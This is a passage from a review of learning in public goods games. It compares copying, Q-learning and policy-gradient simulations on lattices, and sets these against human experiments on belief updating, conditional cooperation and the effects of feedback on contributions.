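The review also covers studies in which rewards that adapt to behaviour raised cooperation, and others in which reputations did so on hypergraphs. In most of the group-game studies, however, the learners' states contain only their own past actions, so the learners cannot recognise a cooperative group when they meet one. The review calls this unrealistic, but also warns against giving simulated players more information than a person could remember or learn from.

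## Simulations that run copying and reinforcement learning in the same game

Zheng and colleagues compared Q-learners with copiers on the same lattice and found that contributors survived at a lower r among the Q-learners. Researchers at Guizhou University have since made the comparison five times, and at r = 4 their copiers cooperated more than their Q-learners.

They also included a third kind of player, the policy-gradient learner. Like Barbosa's actor-critic learners, it directly adjusts its probability of contributing instead of picking the action with the higher score. A neural network computes this probability from what the player sees, which is usually its own last move, how many neighbours contributed and the share of contributors in the whole population.

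Five papers compared the rules step by step. *TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did so at r = 3.3, *PPO-ACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *GRPO-GCC* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) at r = 4.0, *LMFPPO-UBP* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) at r = 4.3, and *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) at r = 4.4. Each paper is named after a new policy-gradient algorithm and uses copying and Q-learning as baselines that the algorithm is meant to outperform.

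All five studies use the usual lattice model, with 200 by 200 players who each earn the total from their five groups. At the start, free riders fill the upper half of the lattice and contributors fill the lower half. The policy-gradient learners have learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 and, where the method uses one, a discount factor of 0.96 or 0.99. They run for 10,000 steps in *PPO-ACT* and 1,000 in the other studies. At r = 3.3 and r = 4.3, the copiers and Q-learners run for 10,000 steps.

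The table gives the final share of contributors in the example runs.

| r | Copying (Fermi rule) | Q-learning | Unmodified policy-gradient learner | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0% | under 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 4.0 | 57% | 41–42% | about 0% | 100% and over 90% |
| 4.3 | 68% | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| 4.4 | 76% | just under 50% | 0% | 100% |

Some of the winning results came from lucky runs. When Yang and colleagues repeated the simulation 50 times at r = 3.3, their new learners averaged only about 12% cooperation. *GRPO-GCC* reports cooperation above 80% from r = 3.6 upwards in its text, but its table of 50 runs gives a 95% confidence interval of 5–22% at r = 3.6.

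### A threshold for copying and a slope for Q-learning

The researchers also varied r, mostly between 3 and 6. Among copiers, contributors survived when r was at least about 3.7 and took over completely when it was at least about 5.1. The lower threshold is close to the 3.74 that Szolnoki and Perc reported for K = 0.5.

At r = 3.3, free riders replaced all the contributors before step 300. Above the threshold, contributors survived in clusters, and at r = 4.4 the remaining free riders formed long, thin strips between the clusters. At r = 4.3, cooperation rose to nearly 80% by step 400, then fell to about 68%. The straight border in the starting pattern, which favours contributors, may explain the early peak.

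Q-learners had no such threshold in this range. About 30% contributed at r = 3.0, and the share rose slowly to no more than 60% at r = 6.0. Contributors and free riders stayed scattered across the lattice.

Cooperation does not get past 60%, although a competent selfish learner would contribute nearly always at r = 6. Contributing across the five groups changes a player's own payoff by r − 5, so at r = 6 the player gains 1 unit and there is no dilemma.

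These Q-learners behave much like players who know the gain from contributing but respond to it weakly. Such a player would contribute with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r−5)/2.4)), where 2.4 is chosen to fit the Q-learners. This is the same kind of curve as the Fermi rule, but applied to the player's own gain.

| r | Q-learners who contribute | Weakly responding player |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | about 30% | 30% |
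| 3.3 | under 40% | 33% |
| 4.0 | 41–42% | 40% |
| 4.3 | 45% | 43% |
| 5.0 | 55% | 50% |
| 6.0 | at most 60% | 60% |

The fit doesn't prove that this is what happens, but it means reciprocity isn't needed as an explanation. Noise in the payoffs could produce the weak response. If half of the others contribute at random, their choices give a player's total payoff a standard deviation of 2.4 units at r = 4, while contributing costs the player only 1 unit. The exploration rule may also keep some contributors in the population. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games (2020)*, Q-learners chose the higher-scoring action more often but always had some chance of choosing the other. Their probability of contributing settled at about 30% and depended little on where they started.

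Whether copying or Q-learning sustains more cooperation therefore depends on r. In the Guizhou simulations, Q-learning sustains more when r is below the threshold for cooperation to survive under copying, because some contributors always remain. Copying overtakes it by r = 4.0.

### How the new algorithms win

Without help, the policy-gradient learners nearly always free ride when r is below 5 and nearly always contribute when it is above 5. Selfish learning should produce this result because contributing changes a player's payoff by r − 5. The policy-gradient learners are better than the Q-learners at finding which action gives the higher payoff, so cooperation nearly disappears when r is below 5.

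Four of the five new algorithms avoid the problem by changing the reward. In *GRPO-GCC*, contributors receive a bonus of g(1 − g) times their payoff, where g is the share of the population that contributes. The bonus is 25% of the payoff when half contribute and zero when everyone does. In *MAPPO-LCR*, players receive 0.75 units for every contributor in the group centred on them, including themselves. In *LMFPPO-UBP*, free riders pay a fine of 0.5 units for each contributing neighbour.

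These changes are large enough to explain the results. The next table shows what a player gains by contributing when half of the others do, and the r at which this gain becomes positive. The last column gives the r at which the simulated learners began to cooperate.

| Reward | Gain from contributing | Positive when r is above | Cooperation in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game payoff only | r − 5 | 5 | from about 5 |
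| Bonus for contributors | 1.75r − 6.25 | 3.57 | from 3.6 |
| 0.75 per contributor in own group | r − 4.25 | 4.25 | from 4.4 |
| Fine on free riders | r − 4 | 4 | between 4.1 and 4.3 |

The bonus also predicts how many players contribute. It shrinks as cooperation spreads, until contributing and free riding yield the same payoff. This happens when 85% of players contribute at r = 3.6, and when 98% do at r = 4.6. Yang and colleagues' example runs settled at about these levels.

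*TUC-PPO* mixes the game payoff with a team reward that goes only to contributors. At r = 3.3, a contributor with two contributing neighbours gets a team reward of 0.98. The algorithm also penalises the learners when the average team reward falls below 0.5.

The copiers and Q-learners played without any of these rewards. Their defeat is evidence that rewarding contributions increases them, but we can infer little from it about policy-gradient learning. A fair test would give every rule the same bonus or fine, but none of the papers reports such a test.

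*PPO-ACT* first trains its learners for 1,000 steps at r = 5, where contributing does not reduce their overall payoff, and then lowers r to 4. It adds no reward. In the example run, everyone contributed from the second step after the drop. Across 50 runs at r = 4, cooperation averaged about 78%, but nearly every run ended with either everyone or no one contributing.

The likely reason is that when everyone contributes, no learner experiences free riding, so none discovers that it would earn more. Luck during training also seems to matter more than r. Average cooperation was about 62% at r = 3.0 but only 40% at r = 3.2, although contributing is less costly at the higher value. Training at r = 5 gave these learners an advantage that the copiers and Q-learners did not have, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rule either.

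The policy-gradient learners may also be less independent than they look. In *MAPPO-LCR*, all 40,000 players share one network, so each update changes everyone's behaviour at once. This makes it easier for the whole population to switch together, and makes the results hard to compare with those for 40,000 players who each copy a neighbour.

### One setting for each rule

The researchers tuned their own algorithms. Yang and colleagues, for example, tried several values of three settings and kept those that produced the most cooperation at r = 5. The four papers with added rewards don't report the copiers' K or the Q-learners' learning, discount and exploration rates, and the table of default settings in *PPO-ACT* also omits them. None of the papers describes tuning the baselines.

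Such settings can strongly affect the results. When Yang and colleagues increased the weight their policy-gradient learner gives to exploration, cooperation appeared at r = 4.5 instead of about 5, without any fine on free riders. Yang and colleagues also found that encouraging more exploration produced cooperation below r = 5 but slowed the move to full cooperation above 5. More random behaviour pulls the population towards a mix of cooperating and free riding, so it appears to help only where the learners would otherwise free ride.

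Zheng and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because they conflict with the Guizhou simulations, in which copying led to more contributing than reinforcement learning at r = 4.0. At the same r, Zheng's contributors died out among copiers, who used K = 0.1, but survived among Q-learners. Contributors survived among the copiers only above r = 4.59, or 4.80 if all the copiers updated at once, and even just above the threshold only about 13% contributed. One difference is that Zheng's Q-learners learned only from the group centred on themselves, where contributing at r = 4 costs 0.2 units instead of 1.

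The five Guizhou studies agree closely, but they share authors and probably baseline code, so they are closer to one comparison at several values of r than to five independent replications.

There is less evidence on populations that use both rules. According to Yang and colleagues, Shen and coauthors combined Q-learning with the Fermi rule in 2024 and found that this made players considerably more cooperative. Foster and colleagues, by contrast, found that introspective players reduced cooperation in mixed populations when r was below G, but their model had no lattice on which clusters could form. Zheng and colleagues suspect that people use both kinds of learning in different situations, but say that only behavioural experiments can settle this.

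### What a Bayesian player would need

None of these simulations includes a Bayesian player. The policy-gradient learners see how many neighbours contribute, but they use this information to find actions that earn more and never estimate what the neighbours will do next.

Adding a Bayesian player would require deciding which players the belief is about. A player's five groups contain twelve other players: the four neighbours and eight who are further away. The simplest choice is a single probability θ that a neighbour contributes, which the player updates by counting how many of the four did.

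The modeller must also specify how the player acts on this belief, and that choice could decide the outcome. A selfish player who considers only the current round would ignore the belief and behave like the unmodified policy-gradient learners. If players instead contributed with a probability equal to their belief, and all started from a Beta(2,2) prior, average cooperation would stay near 50% at every r in a population this large. They would beat the copiers at r = 3.3 and lose to them at r = 4.0, but only because their rule ignores r.

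A more interesting Bayesian player would estimate how neighbours respond to a contribution. At r = 4, contributing lowers the player's own payoff by 1 unit. A neighbour who contributes in return raises it by 1.6 units, because they share two groups. With four neighbours and a discount factor of 0.9, contributing increases the player's discounted payoff if it raises each neighbour's chance of contributing in the next round by more than about 17 percentage points. The required increase is 36 points at r = 3.3 and 9 points at r = 4.4. Such a player would have a selfish reason to cooperate and would respond to r, so its results could be compared with those of far-sighted Q-learners that see the same neighbours.

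## Experiments that record what people expect of their group

The designer of a simulation chooses what a Bayesian player believes. To learn how real people form beliefs about their group, experimenters ask them to guess what the others will contribute, and pay them for accuracy. The guesses show how much each observation changes a person's beliefs, and comparing them with the person's own contributions shows how people act on those beliefs.

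Asking people what they expect can also change how they behave. Kovářík's *Belief Formation and Evolution in Public Good Games* found that the role of belief questions affected both contributions and expectations. Experimenters usually pay little for accurate guesses compared with earnings from the game, so that participants don't use their guesses to insure against a bad round.

### Learning about people and learning about chance

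In *Expectation Formation in Step-Level Public Good Games*, Offerman and colleagues recorded paid guesses in a step-level game and in a game against nature, where chance takes the place of other people. Beliefs developed in the same way in both games. They take this as evidence that people learn as naive Bayesians do, because someone who thinks strategically about other players should learn about them differently than about a random process.

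Offerman and colleagues also found that participants did not give extra weight to either the earliest or the latest observations. This is consistent with a Bayesian who counts contributors and treats all rounds alike. But participants differed in the errors they made, so the model describes a typical person better than any particular one.

Brañas-Garza and Espinosa (2011), in *Unraveling Public Good Games*, took a less favorable view of how people learn. They had 48 economics students in Granada play five rounds in fixed groups of four, with 100 coins each per round and r = 1.5. After each round, the students saw their own earnings, from which they could work out their group's total contribution. After the last round, the students guessed the average contribution of all 48 participants in each of the five rounds.

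Contributions averaged 35 coins in the first three rounds and 18 in the last two. The students' guesses averaged 33 and 29. The students missed most of the late drop, although 10 of the 12 groups had just been through one, and 25 of the 48 students predicted no late drop. Brañas-Garza and Espinosa estimated that the students gave a weight of about 14% to what they had seen and 86% to their priors, and concluded that people hardly update.

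The 14% is not comparable with the weights on new evidence discussed so far, because the students made all five guesses at the end. The estimate measures how closely a student's guesses followed the round-to-round changes in their own group's behavior. A student who averaged everything the group had done and guessed that number for every round would have an estimated weight on experience of zero, even though the guess came entirely from experience. The students were also guessing about 48 people after watching only a few, so they had good reason not to follow their own group closely. The experiment is strong evidence that people don't foresee the end of cooperation, but weaker evidence that they ignore what they see.

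### A belief equation for people

Fischbacher and Gächter asked participants in every round to guess the average contribution of the other three group members, so their data show how beliefs changed from round to round. Each of the 140 participants took part in two experiments, one of which was the standard four-player game, repeated for ten rounds with these guesses. The computer reshuffled the groups each round, so participants had little reason to build a reputation. They learned their group's total contribution after guessing. An exact guess earned three extra points, and a guess that was one or two tokens off earned less.

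The other experiment measured how people respond to a given level of cooperation. Participants filled in a schedule showing how much they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. They also chose one contribution without knowing what the others would do. The computer then picked one member of each group at random and used that person's schedule, while the other three gave the amounts they had already chosen. Any line of the schedule might count, so participants had a reason to fill it in honestly.

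Based on these schedules, 55% of participants were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what others gave. 12% gave more as others gave more, up to a point, and then gave less. The remaining 10% fitted no category. The schedules were similar whether participants completed them at the start of the session, as half the sessions required, or at the end.

Contributions and beliefs declined in all six sessions, and average contributions were nearly always below average beliefs. Fischbacher and Gächter found that this equation described the beliefs well:

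belief = 0.118 + 0.415 × others' last average contribution + 0.569 × previous belief

The two weights add up to 0.984, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. The belief therefore moves about 42% of the way from its old value to what the others just gave. Contributions from earlier rounds added nothing once the equation included the previous belief.

The weights were also about the same in the first five rounds as in the last five, so participants reacted to a single round about as strongly near the end as at the start. A Bayesian who counts contributors, with a Beta(2,2) prior and three others in the group, would give new evidence an average weight of 0.29 over the updates in the first half of the experiment and 0.12 in the second half.

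A constant weight on the latest round makes sense if the group's behaviour keeps changing, but it is harder to justify when groups are reshuffled. Participants met three new people each round, all drawn from the same session of 20 or 24. The last three people they met were therefore no better a guide to the next three than those from five rounds earlier, unless behaviour across the whole session had changed in the meantime. Average contributions did fall, but only by about 0.64 tokens a round, or 3% of the endowment. That is too slow to justify a weight of 0.42, so participants seem to have overreacted to the latest round.

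This conflicts with Offerman and colleagues' finding that people give recent rounds no extra weight. The difference may come from the games. Contributions in a linear game usually keep falling, so old rounds are misleading, and people who notice this have a reason to rely on recent ones.

People who stay with the same partners also have more reason to attend to the previous round. Smith (2014), in *On the Dynamics of Contributions and Beliefs in Repeated Public Good Games*, analysed 20 rounds played by 64 people in fixed groups of four. Beliefs rose by 0.54 tokens for each extra token in the others' average contribution in the previous round, but by only 0.18 for each extra token in the person's previous belief. These figures are only roughly comparable with 0.415 and 0.569, because Smith's equation also includes a fixed level of optimism for each person, which accounts for some of the effect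 attributed to the previous belief in the other equation.

### The pace of decline and its end point

Beliefs and contributions could both fall for two reasons. People might become more pessimistic over time regardless of what others do, or they might give slightly less than they expect from others and so disappoint one another. Fischbacher and Gächter distinguished between these explanations by simulating their experimental sessions with the actual groupings and first-round choices. They combined three ways of responding to a belief with two ways of forming one.

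| Response to beliefs | Belief equals the others' last contribution | Belief follows the estimated equation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect matching | Stays at 8 tokens | Stays close to 8 tokens |
| Each participant's own response | Falls faster than in the experiment | Follows the experiment closely |
| The average schedule for everyone | Falls too fast, then levels off | Falls at about the right speed, then levels off |

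People who contribute exactly what they expect others to contribute keep cooperating under either belief rule, so the way people form beliefs does not cause the decline. A group of them that starts at 8 tokens would still give 7.9 in round ten. The weights in the belief rule sum to 0.984, which alone would reduce contributions by 14% over nine rounds, but the constant of 0.118 offsets nearly all of that.

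Contributions from imperfect conditional cooperators decline under both rules, even when the group has no free riders. When Fischbacher and Gächter replaced all the participants with identical simulated copies of the average person, contributions fell almost as much as the real ones, but levelled off in the last few rounds while the real ones kept falling.

The arithmetic for the average person is short. The average schedule is:

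contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution

If everyone gives 8 tokens in the first round and always expects the others to repeat their last contribution, each person gives 0.956 + 0.425 × 8 = 4.4 tokens in the second round, 2.8 in the third and 2.1 in the fourth. Contributions level off at 0.956/(1 − 0.425), or about 1.7 tokens, where people give exactly what they expect others to give.

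With slower learning, the group approaches the same outcome but takes longer. In the table, everyone starts with a contribution of 8 tokens and a belief of 8 tokens. The shrinking weights are those of a Bayesian who has a Beta(2,2) prior and observes three other group members.

| Response to beliefs | Weight on new evidence | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
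| Average schedule | 1 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Average schedule | 0.42 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Average schedule | Shrinking | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Estimated from play | 0.42 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Perfect matching | Any | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The belief rule determines how quickly contributions change, while the response to beliefs determines the level at which they settle. A group of Bayesians with shrinking weights would give 2.9 tokens in round ten, nearly 50% more than a group with a constant weight of 0.42. The Bayesians would give more only because they learn about one another more slowly, but an experimenter who stopped at round ten would conclude that they cooperate better.

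The fourth row is based on how people behaved in Fischbacher and Gächter's ten-round game, where they gave more than their schedules implied. Their contributions were close to a weighted average of what their schedules prescribed and what they expected from the others. Under this rule, someone with the average schedule gives 0.77 tokens more for each extra token expected. The calculated contribution in round ten is then 2.0 tokens, which matches the straight line that best fits the actual contributions.

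Ten rounds are too few to show where a group's contributions will end up, because two different responses lead to the same contribution in round ten even though one group's contributions are heading toward 1.7 tokens and the other's toward zero.

The point where a group settles is also an equilibrium, because each member contributes the amount they prefer given what the others contribute. Wolff (2025) calculated equilibria from measured schedules and compared them with people's contributions in a game played only once. The equilibria predicted average behaviour well, and even better when participants could see one another's schedules. Someone who knows how the others respond may therefore be able to work out where the group will settle without playing the rounds.

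### Whether beliefs drive contributions

All of this assumes that people form a belief first and then choose a contribution based on it. They might instead decide what to give and then assume that others will give about the same amount, in which case beliefs and contributions would also be correlated.

One way to test the assumption is to withhold the information people would use to update their beliefs. Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues (2009), in *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation*, had 36 people in Bari play ten rounds in fixed groups of three and guess their partners' total contribution each round. Half learned their partners' total and their own payoff after every round. The other half learned nothing until the end. The table gives contributions and guesses as shares of the endowment.

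| | Contribution, round 1 | Contribution, average of all rounds | Guess, round 1 | Guess, average of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 35% | 24% | 43% | 33% |
| Without feedback | 39% | 41% | 47% | 51% |

Contributions and beliefs declined only among participants who saw results. This counts against the idea that people work out the advantage of free riding just by thinking about the game for longer. The decline fits belief updating and reinforcement learning equally well, because the same feedback also showed participants what they had earned.

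Participants also expected their partners to give 8–10 percentage points more than they themselves gave, and this optimism did not fade. Slow learning can explain at most part of it. A slow learner's beliefs lag behind falling contributions, and with a fall of 2 points a round, as in the groups with feedback, a weight of 0.42 would produce a lag of about 5 points. But participants without feedback were just as optimistic, even though their partners' contributions were not falling. A Bayesian who saw the results should have corrected any optimism that was not due to lag.

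#### Separating cause from projection

Smith (2012), in *Estimating the causal effect of beliefs on contributions*, used instrumental variables. This method involves finding something that changes beliefs but has no other influence on contributions, then checking whether contributions change with it. The estimated effect of beliefs on contributions was about half the estimate from an ordinary regression.

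In the 2014 analysis of the same data, an ordinary regression showed that people contributed 0.77 tokens more for each extra token they expected from the others. When Smith used only the part of the belief that followed from the previous belief and the others' last contributions, the estimate fell to 0.39. Giving one token more also raised a person's belief about the others' contributions by 0.15 tokens, though this estimate is less certain. Researchers use the term "projection" for this tendency to expect others to act like oneself.

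Smith also tested whether changes in beliefs come before changes in contributions, or the reverse. A person's past beliefs did not help predict their contributions after Smith controlled for past contributions by that person and by the others. Past contributions did not help predict beliefs in the same test either. Smith concludes that the two decline together, which challenges the simple sequence in which people form a belief and then act on it.

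These estimates may explain why Fischbacher and Gächter's participants seemed more responsive in the ten-round game than in their schedules. The response estimated from play was 0.77, the same as in Smith's ordinary regression. Smith's causal estimate is much closer to the schedules. His equation also includes the effect of a person's last contribution on the next one, so a lasting rise of one token in beliefs eventually raises contributions by about 0.47 tokens, compared with 0.43 for the average schedule. People filling in a schedule are told what the others give, so projection cannot affect their answers. Part of the stronger response in the ten-round game may therefore have come from people expecting others to be like themselves.

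Smith's method does not clearly separate belief updating from reinforcement learning, because generous contributions from others in the last round raise both a player's expectations and the player's earnings. A reinforcement learner who had just contributed would be more likely to do so again because of those earnings, without forming any belief. Smith's statistical checks did not reject the method, but they cannot rule out this explanation.

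#### Changing beliefs on purpose

Experimenters can avoid the problem by changing participants' beliefs. In *Explaining Conditional Cooperation in Repeated Public Goods Games*, Healy and Nielsen (2017) had participants play ten rounds in groups of three that changed each round. Participants chose to give $0, $5 or $10. Some then saw what people in an earlier session had contributed, and everyone could revise their choice.

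A one-dollar difference in the information moved beliefs by about 35 cents and contributions by about 5 cents, though the change in contributions was not statistically different from zero. Dividing the change in contributions by the change in beliefs gives an effect of roughly 0.15 dollars for each extra dollar expected, but the uncertainty range includes Smith's 0.39. People may also be reluctant to change a decision they have just made, which would hide some of the effect.

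Other participants saw what people in the earlier session had expected from one another. This information did change contributions, by about 10 cents per dollar. Healy and Nielsen suggest that people feel guilty about giving less than others expect of them. A naive Bayesian model doesn't represent what others expect. The Bayesian Reciprocator model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tracks what others believe about the agent, but uses this to judge their motives and doesn't include guilt.

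De Oliveira, Spraggon and Denny (2016), in *Instrumenting Beliefs in Threshold Public Goods*, changed participants' beliefs before they chose how much to give. The researchers ran an online threshold game with four players, who each had 10 cents. If the group gave at least 20 cents in total, every member received 20 cents. Some participants first saw ten contributions from earlier players. For part of the sample, the researchers picked sets of ten that averaged either 2 or 8 cents.

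Among participants who made two decisions, those who expected one cent more from each of the others gave 0.45 cents more in the second decision. De Oliveira and colleagues found no sign that projection distorted the ordinary estimates. They asked participants for their beliefs before asking for their contributions, whereas Smith's participants entered both on the same screen, which may have encouraged them to make the two numbers agree.

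Someone who expects 4 cents from each of the other three needs to give 8 cents to reach the threshold, but someone who expects 6 cents from each needs to give only 2, so a selfish player in that range gives less as expectations rise. A positive average response to expectations therefore suggests that many people wanted to match others' contributions. It does not rule out selfishness, because selfish players also give nothing when they expect too little from others for the group to reach the threshold. De Oliveira and colleagues report that in step-level games, by contrast, Offerman and colleagues found people more likely to contribute when they thought their own contribution would take the group over the threshold.

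The next table collects the estimates of how much more people give when they expect one unit more from each of the others.

| Source | How the belief varied | Extra contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and Gächter, ten-round game | On its own, during play | 0.77 |
| Smith, ordinary regression | On its own, during play | 0.77 |
| Fischbacher and Gächter, schedules | The question stated what the others gave | 0.43 |
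| Smith, instrumental variables | With earlier beliefs and contributions | 0.39 |
| De Oliveira and colleagues, threshold game | With information from earlier players | 0.45 |
| Healy and Nielsen | With information from an earlier session | about 0.15 |

Beliefs seem to affect contributions, but much less than perfect matching would require. The estimates come from different games, and only the last two are based on information that the experimenters supplied.

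A conversation can raise expectations too. *The role of personality beliefs and “small talk” in strategic behaviour* reports that players in the treatment group expected 13 units from their partner and gave 12.6, while the control group expected 10.3 and gave 9.8. Contributions rose by about as much as expectations. But people who have chatted may also like each other more, which would increase giving directly, so the change in expectations may not explain the whole rise.

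*An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration* reports that the option to leave can also make people more optimistic about their group. In its threshold game, players could take a safe 20 units instead of joining in. Cooperating paid 30 if enough of the group cooperated and nothing otherwise, so players could expect to earn more by cooperating than by leaving only if they thought the chance of success was above two thirds. Anyone who stays to cooperate must therefore be fairly optimistic, and the other players can take that into account.

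### Groups that begin with different beliefs

The average belief can hide large differences between people. Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and Smith (2017), in *Belief heterogeneity and contributions decay among conditional cooperators in public goods games*, found that some conditional cooperators start out optimistic about their group and others pessimistic. A pessimist gives little at first and looks like a free rider, but would give more in a group that gave more. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that these differences can reduce contributions over time, in addition to the effect of people giving less than they expect others to give.

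Different starting beliefs do not by themselves lower the average contribution. Suppose two members of a group of four expect the others to give 16 tokens each on average, two expect 4, and everyone gives what they expect. The optimists see the other three give 8 on average, 8 less than they expected, and the pessimists see them give 12, 8 more than they expected. If everyone moves their expectation 42% of the way toward what they saw, the optimists next give 12.6 and the pessimists 7.4, so the average contribution stays at 10.

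The average falls only if players adjust their beliefs more when others give less than expected than when others give more. If the pessimists in the example moved their beliefs only 20% of the way toward what they observed, they would next give 5.6 tokens and the average would drop to 9.1. Fischbacher and Gächter's simulation of perfect matchers started with the real differences in first-round beliefs and contributions, but average contributions stayed level because all the simulated players used the same weight.

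Some evidence supports such an imbalance. Smith cites earlier work in which people who had given more than their group's average tended to cut back, while those who had given less kept giving the same amount. Smith therefore expected contributions to fall most in groups whose members had given very different amounts. In the 20-round data, the average contribution fell by a further 0.14 tokens for each extra token of standard deviation in the previous round's contributions. Four other data sets, including Fischbacher and Gächter's, showed an effect in the same direction.

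The pattern is weak, explaining only 2% of the variation in the 20-round data, and part of it may come from groups where everyone already gives nothing. Contributions in those groups neither differ nor fall further, which would produce a link between differences and decline even if nobody reacted more strongly to bad news.

### When people change how they respond

People with the same expectations may act on them differently. *The self-interest of adolescents overrules cooperation in social dilemmas* (2026) compared adolescents with adults in a repeated game with a partner. The researchers inferred each person's expectations by fitting a model to their choices, and also asked participants every 15 rounds how cooperative the partner seemed. Both age groups expected more cooperation from a partner who kept cooperating. The adolescents cooperated less because, according to the model, they found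 returning a partner's cooperation less rewarding.

The end-point calculation also assumes that a person's response stays the same throughout the game. In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, participants who filled in their schedules after the ten rounds gave much the same answers as those who did so before, which supports this assumption. But each person filled in a schedule only once, so the experiment could not show whether individuals changed.

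In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) asked participants for a new schedule of responses every round. The 134 participants played ten rounds of a two-player game, each time with a randomly chosen partner. One player moved first and the other responded. Each had 100 tokens and could transfer 0, 50 or 100 to the other, who received three times that amount. Participants stated in advance what they would transfer as first mover and how they would respond to each possible transfer as second mover. They also earned money for accurate beliefs about their partner's choices.

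About two thirds of participants began as conditional cooperators, much as in other experiments, but only 26% of all participants kept the same schedule throughout. Andreozzi and colleagues called a person stable if their first-round schedule was also the one they used most often in the last five rounds.

| Schedule in the first round | Share who were stable |
|---|---|
| Always transfer nothing | 77% |
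| Match the other's transfer exactly | 30% |
| Give more when the other does, without exact matching | 48% |
| Give most in response to a medium transfer | 30% |

Players of the kind that would sustain cooperation in the simulations were among the least stable. Many of them ended up transferring nothing, regardless of what their partner did, while selfish players almost never became cooperative.

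Falling expectations explain only part of this decline. Participants who expected generous responses from others were more likely to have a cooperative schedule themselves. The odds of having one fell by about 21% a round when Andreozzi and colleagues left beliefs out of their analysis and by about 16% when they included them, so something other than the measured beliefs was making people less willing to reciprocate.

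Andreozzi and colleagues offer three explanations for why people cooperate early and then stop. People may reciprocate attitudes as well as actions, and stop cooperating when they learn that others would exploit them. They may have been selfish from the start but needed time to see that free riding pays more, in which case some early cooperation reflects confusion about the game. Or they may cooperate early because they could meet the same people again, and stop as the end approaches.

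The experiment tested the first explanation. In half of the sessions, first movers saw their partner's full schedule after each round, so they learned directly how many others would exploit a cooperator. If that knowledge drove people to defect, cooperative schedules should have disappeared faster in those sessions, but they did not. Andreozzi and colleagues take this as a sign that learning about the game mattered more than learning about the other players. The result does not separate the second explanation from the third, since both predict the same decline whether or not people see schedules.

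Earlier studies had reported stable preferences, but mostly for whole groups. Andreozzi and colleagues point out that in one of them, nearly two thirds of participants changed category during five rounds. In another, which measured schedules three times over five months, nearly half did. The overall mix can stay the same while individuals move between categories. In the ten-round experiment, however, most of the movement was towards selfishness.

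This kind of drift can end cooperation even in a group that starts with only perfect matchers, people who give exactly what they expect others to give. Suppose everyone in a large population gives 10 tokens at first. After each round, beliefs move 42% of the way toward that round's average contribution, and 5% of the remaining matchers become free riders. By round ten, 63% of people are still perfect matchers, but the average contribution has fallen to about 3 tokens. Someone who measured schedules only at the start would predict that contributions stay at 10.

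## Experiments that control what players can see

Someone who gives less after a disappointing round may have lowered their expectations of the group, or may be responding to how little they earned from giving. The usual experiment can't separate these explanations, because generous partners raise both a player's expectations and their earnings. But belief learners rely on others' contributions, reinforcement learners on their own earnings, and copiers on other people's earnings and behaviour. Experimenters can therefore test the rules by choosing which of this information players see.

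### Own earnings or others' contributions

*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) reports an experiment in which 616 people in Lausanne played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 units each per round and r = 1.6. The experiment used Fischbacher and Gächter's instructions and varied only the feedback. After each round, some groups saw only their own earnings, some saw only what group members had contributed, some saw both, and some saw neither. Nobody saw anyone else's earnings.

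A player who sees only their own earnings can work out what the others gave. Someone who contributes 10 units and earns 22 must have received 12 from the pot, so the group gave 30 and the other three gave 20. A belief learner who does this arithmetic has the same evidence in three of the four treatments and should behave the same way in all three. A reinforcement learner should respond only when earnings appear on the screen. The table compares the results with these predictions, which assume that belief learners give slightly less than they expect others to give.

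| Feedback | Belief learner | Reinforcement learner | Change in contributions per round (percentage points) | Groups with a statistically significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | No change | −1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | Decline | No change | −1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | Decline | Decline | −3.6 | 70% |
| Both | Decline | Decline | −3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% of the endowment among people who saw their earnings, and from 47% to 29% among people who saw contributions. Showing both made the decline 1.5 points a round faster than showing contributions alone, although anyone who understood the game could have calculated the earnings.

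The results are closer to the predictions for reinforcement learning, but neither rule explains why contributions fell without feedback. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that people used the time to think and reread the instructions. Neugebauer and colleagues found no such fall, though only 18 of their participants played without feedback.

The experiment shows that earnings matter, but it does not rule out a sizeable effect of seeing others' contributions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call that effect negligible, which is too strong a word. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw others' contributions than in groups with no feedback, and the uncertainty range extends to about 2.2 points. The top of that range exceeds the 1.7-point difference between the groups that saw earnings and those that saw contributions.

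Participants also played one round with computers before the main game and one after it, and those who had seen their earnings improved most at keeping their money. Resentment towards human partners should not change how people treat a computer. This result therefore counts against one possible defence of conditional cooperation, which is that a low payoff on the screen makes people feel let down more sharply than a low group average does.

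Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from Burton-Chellew and a few co-authors, so results from other teams are valuable. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, studied people in a competitive setting and found that those with information about their own payoffs cooperated less in the long run. With more of this information, people were less likely to switch to rules of thumb that favour cooperation.

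### Playing without knowing it is a game

The black-box experiments remove social information. In *Learning in a black box*, Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) gave 236 people 40 coins a round and told them they could put coins into a box that would return some other number of coins, partly at random. In fact, the returns came from a public goods game with three other participants, and the computer reshuffled the groups every round. Each person played 20 rounds with r = 1.6 and 20 with r = 6.4. They also played both versions with the rules explained, and in those games they saw either their group's contributions or both contributions and earnings.

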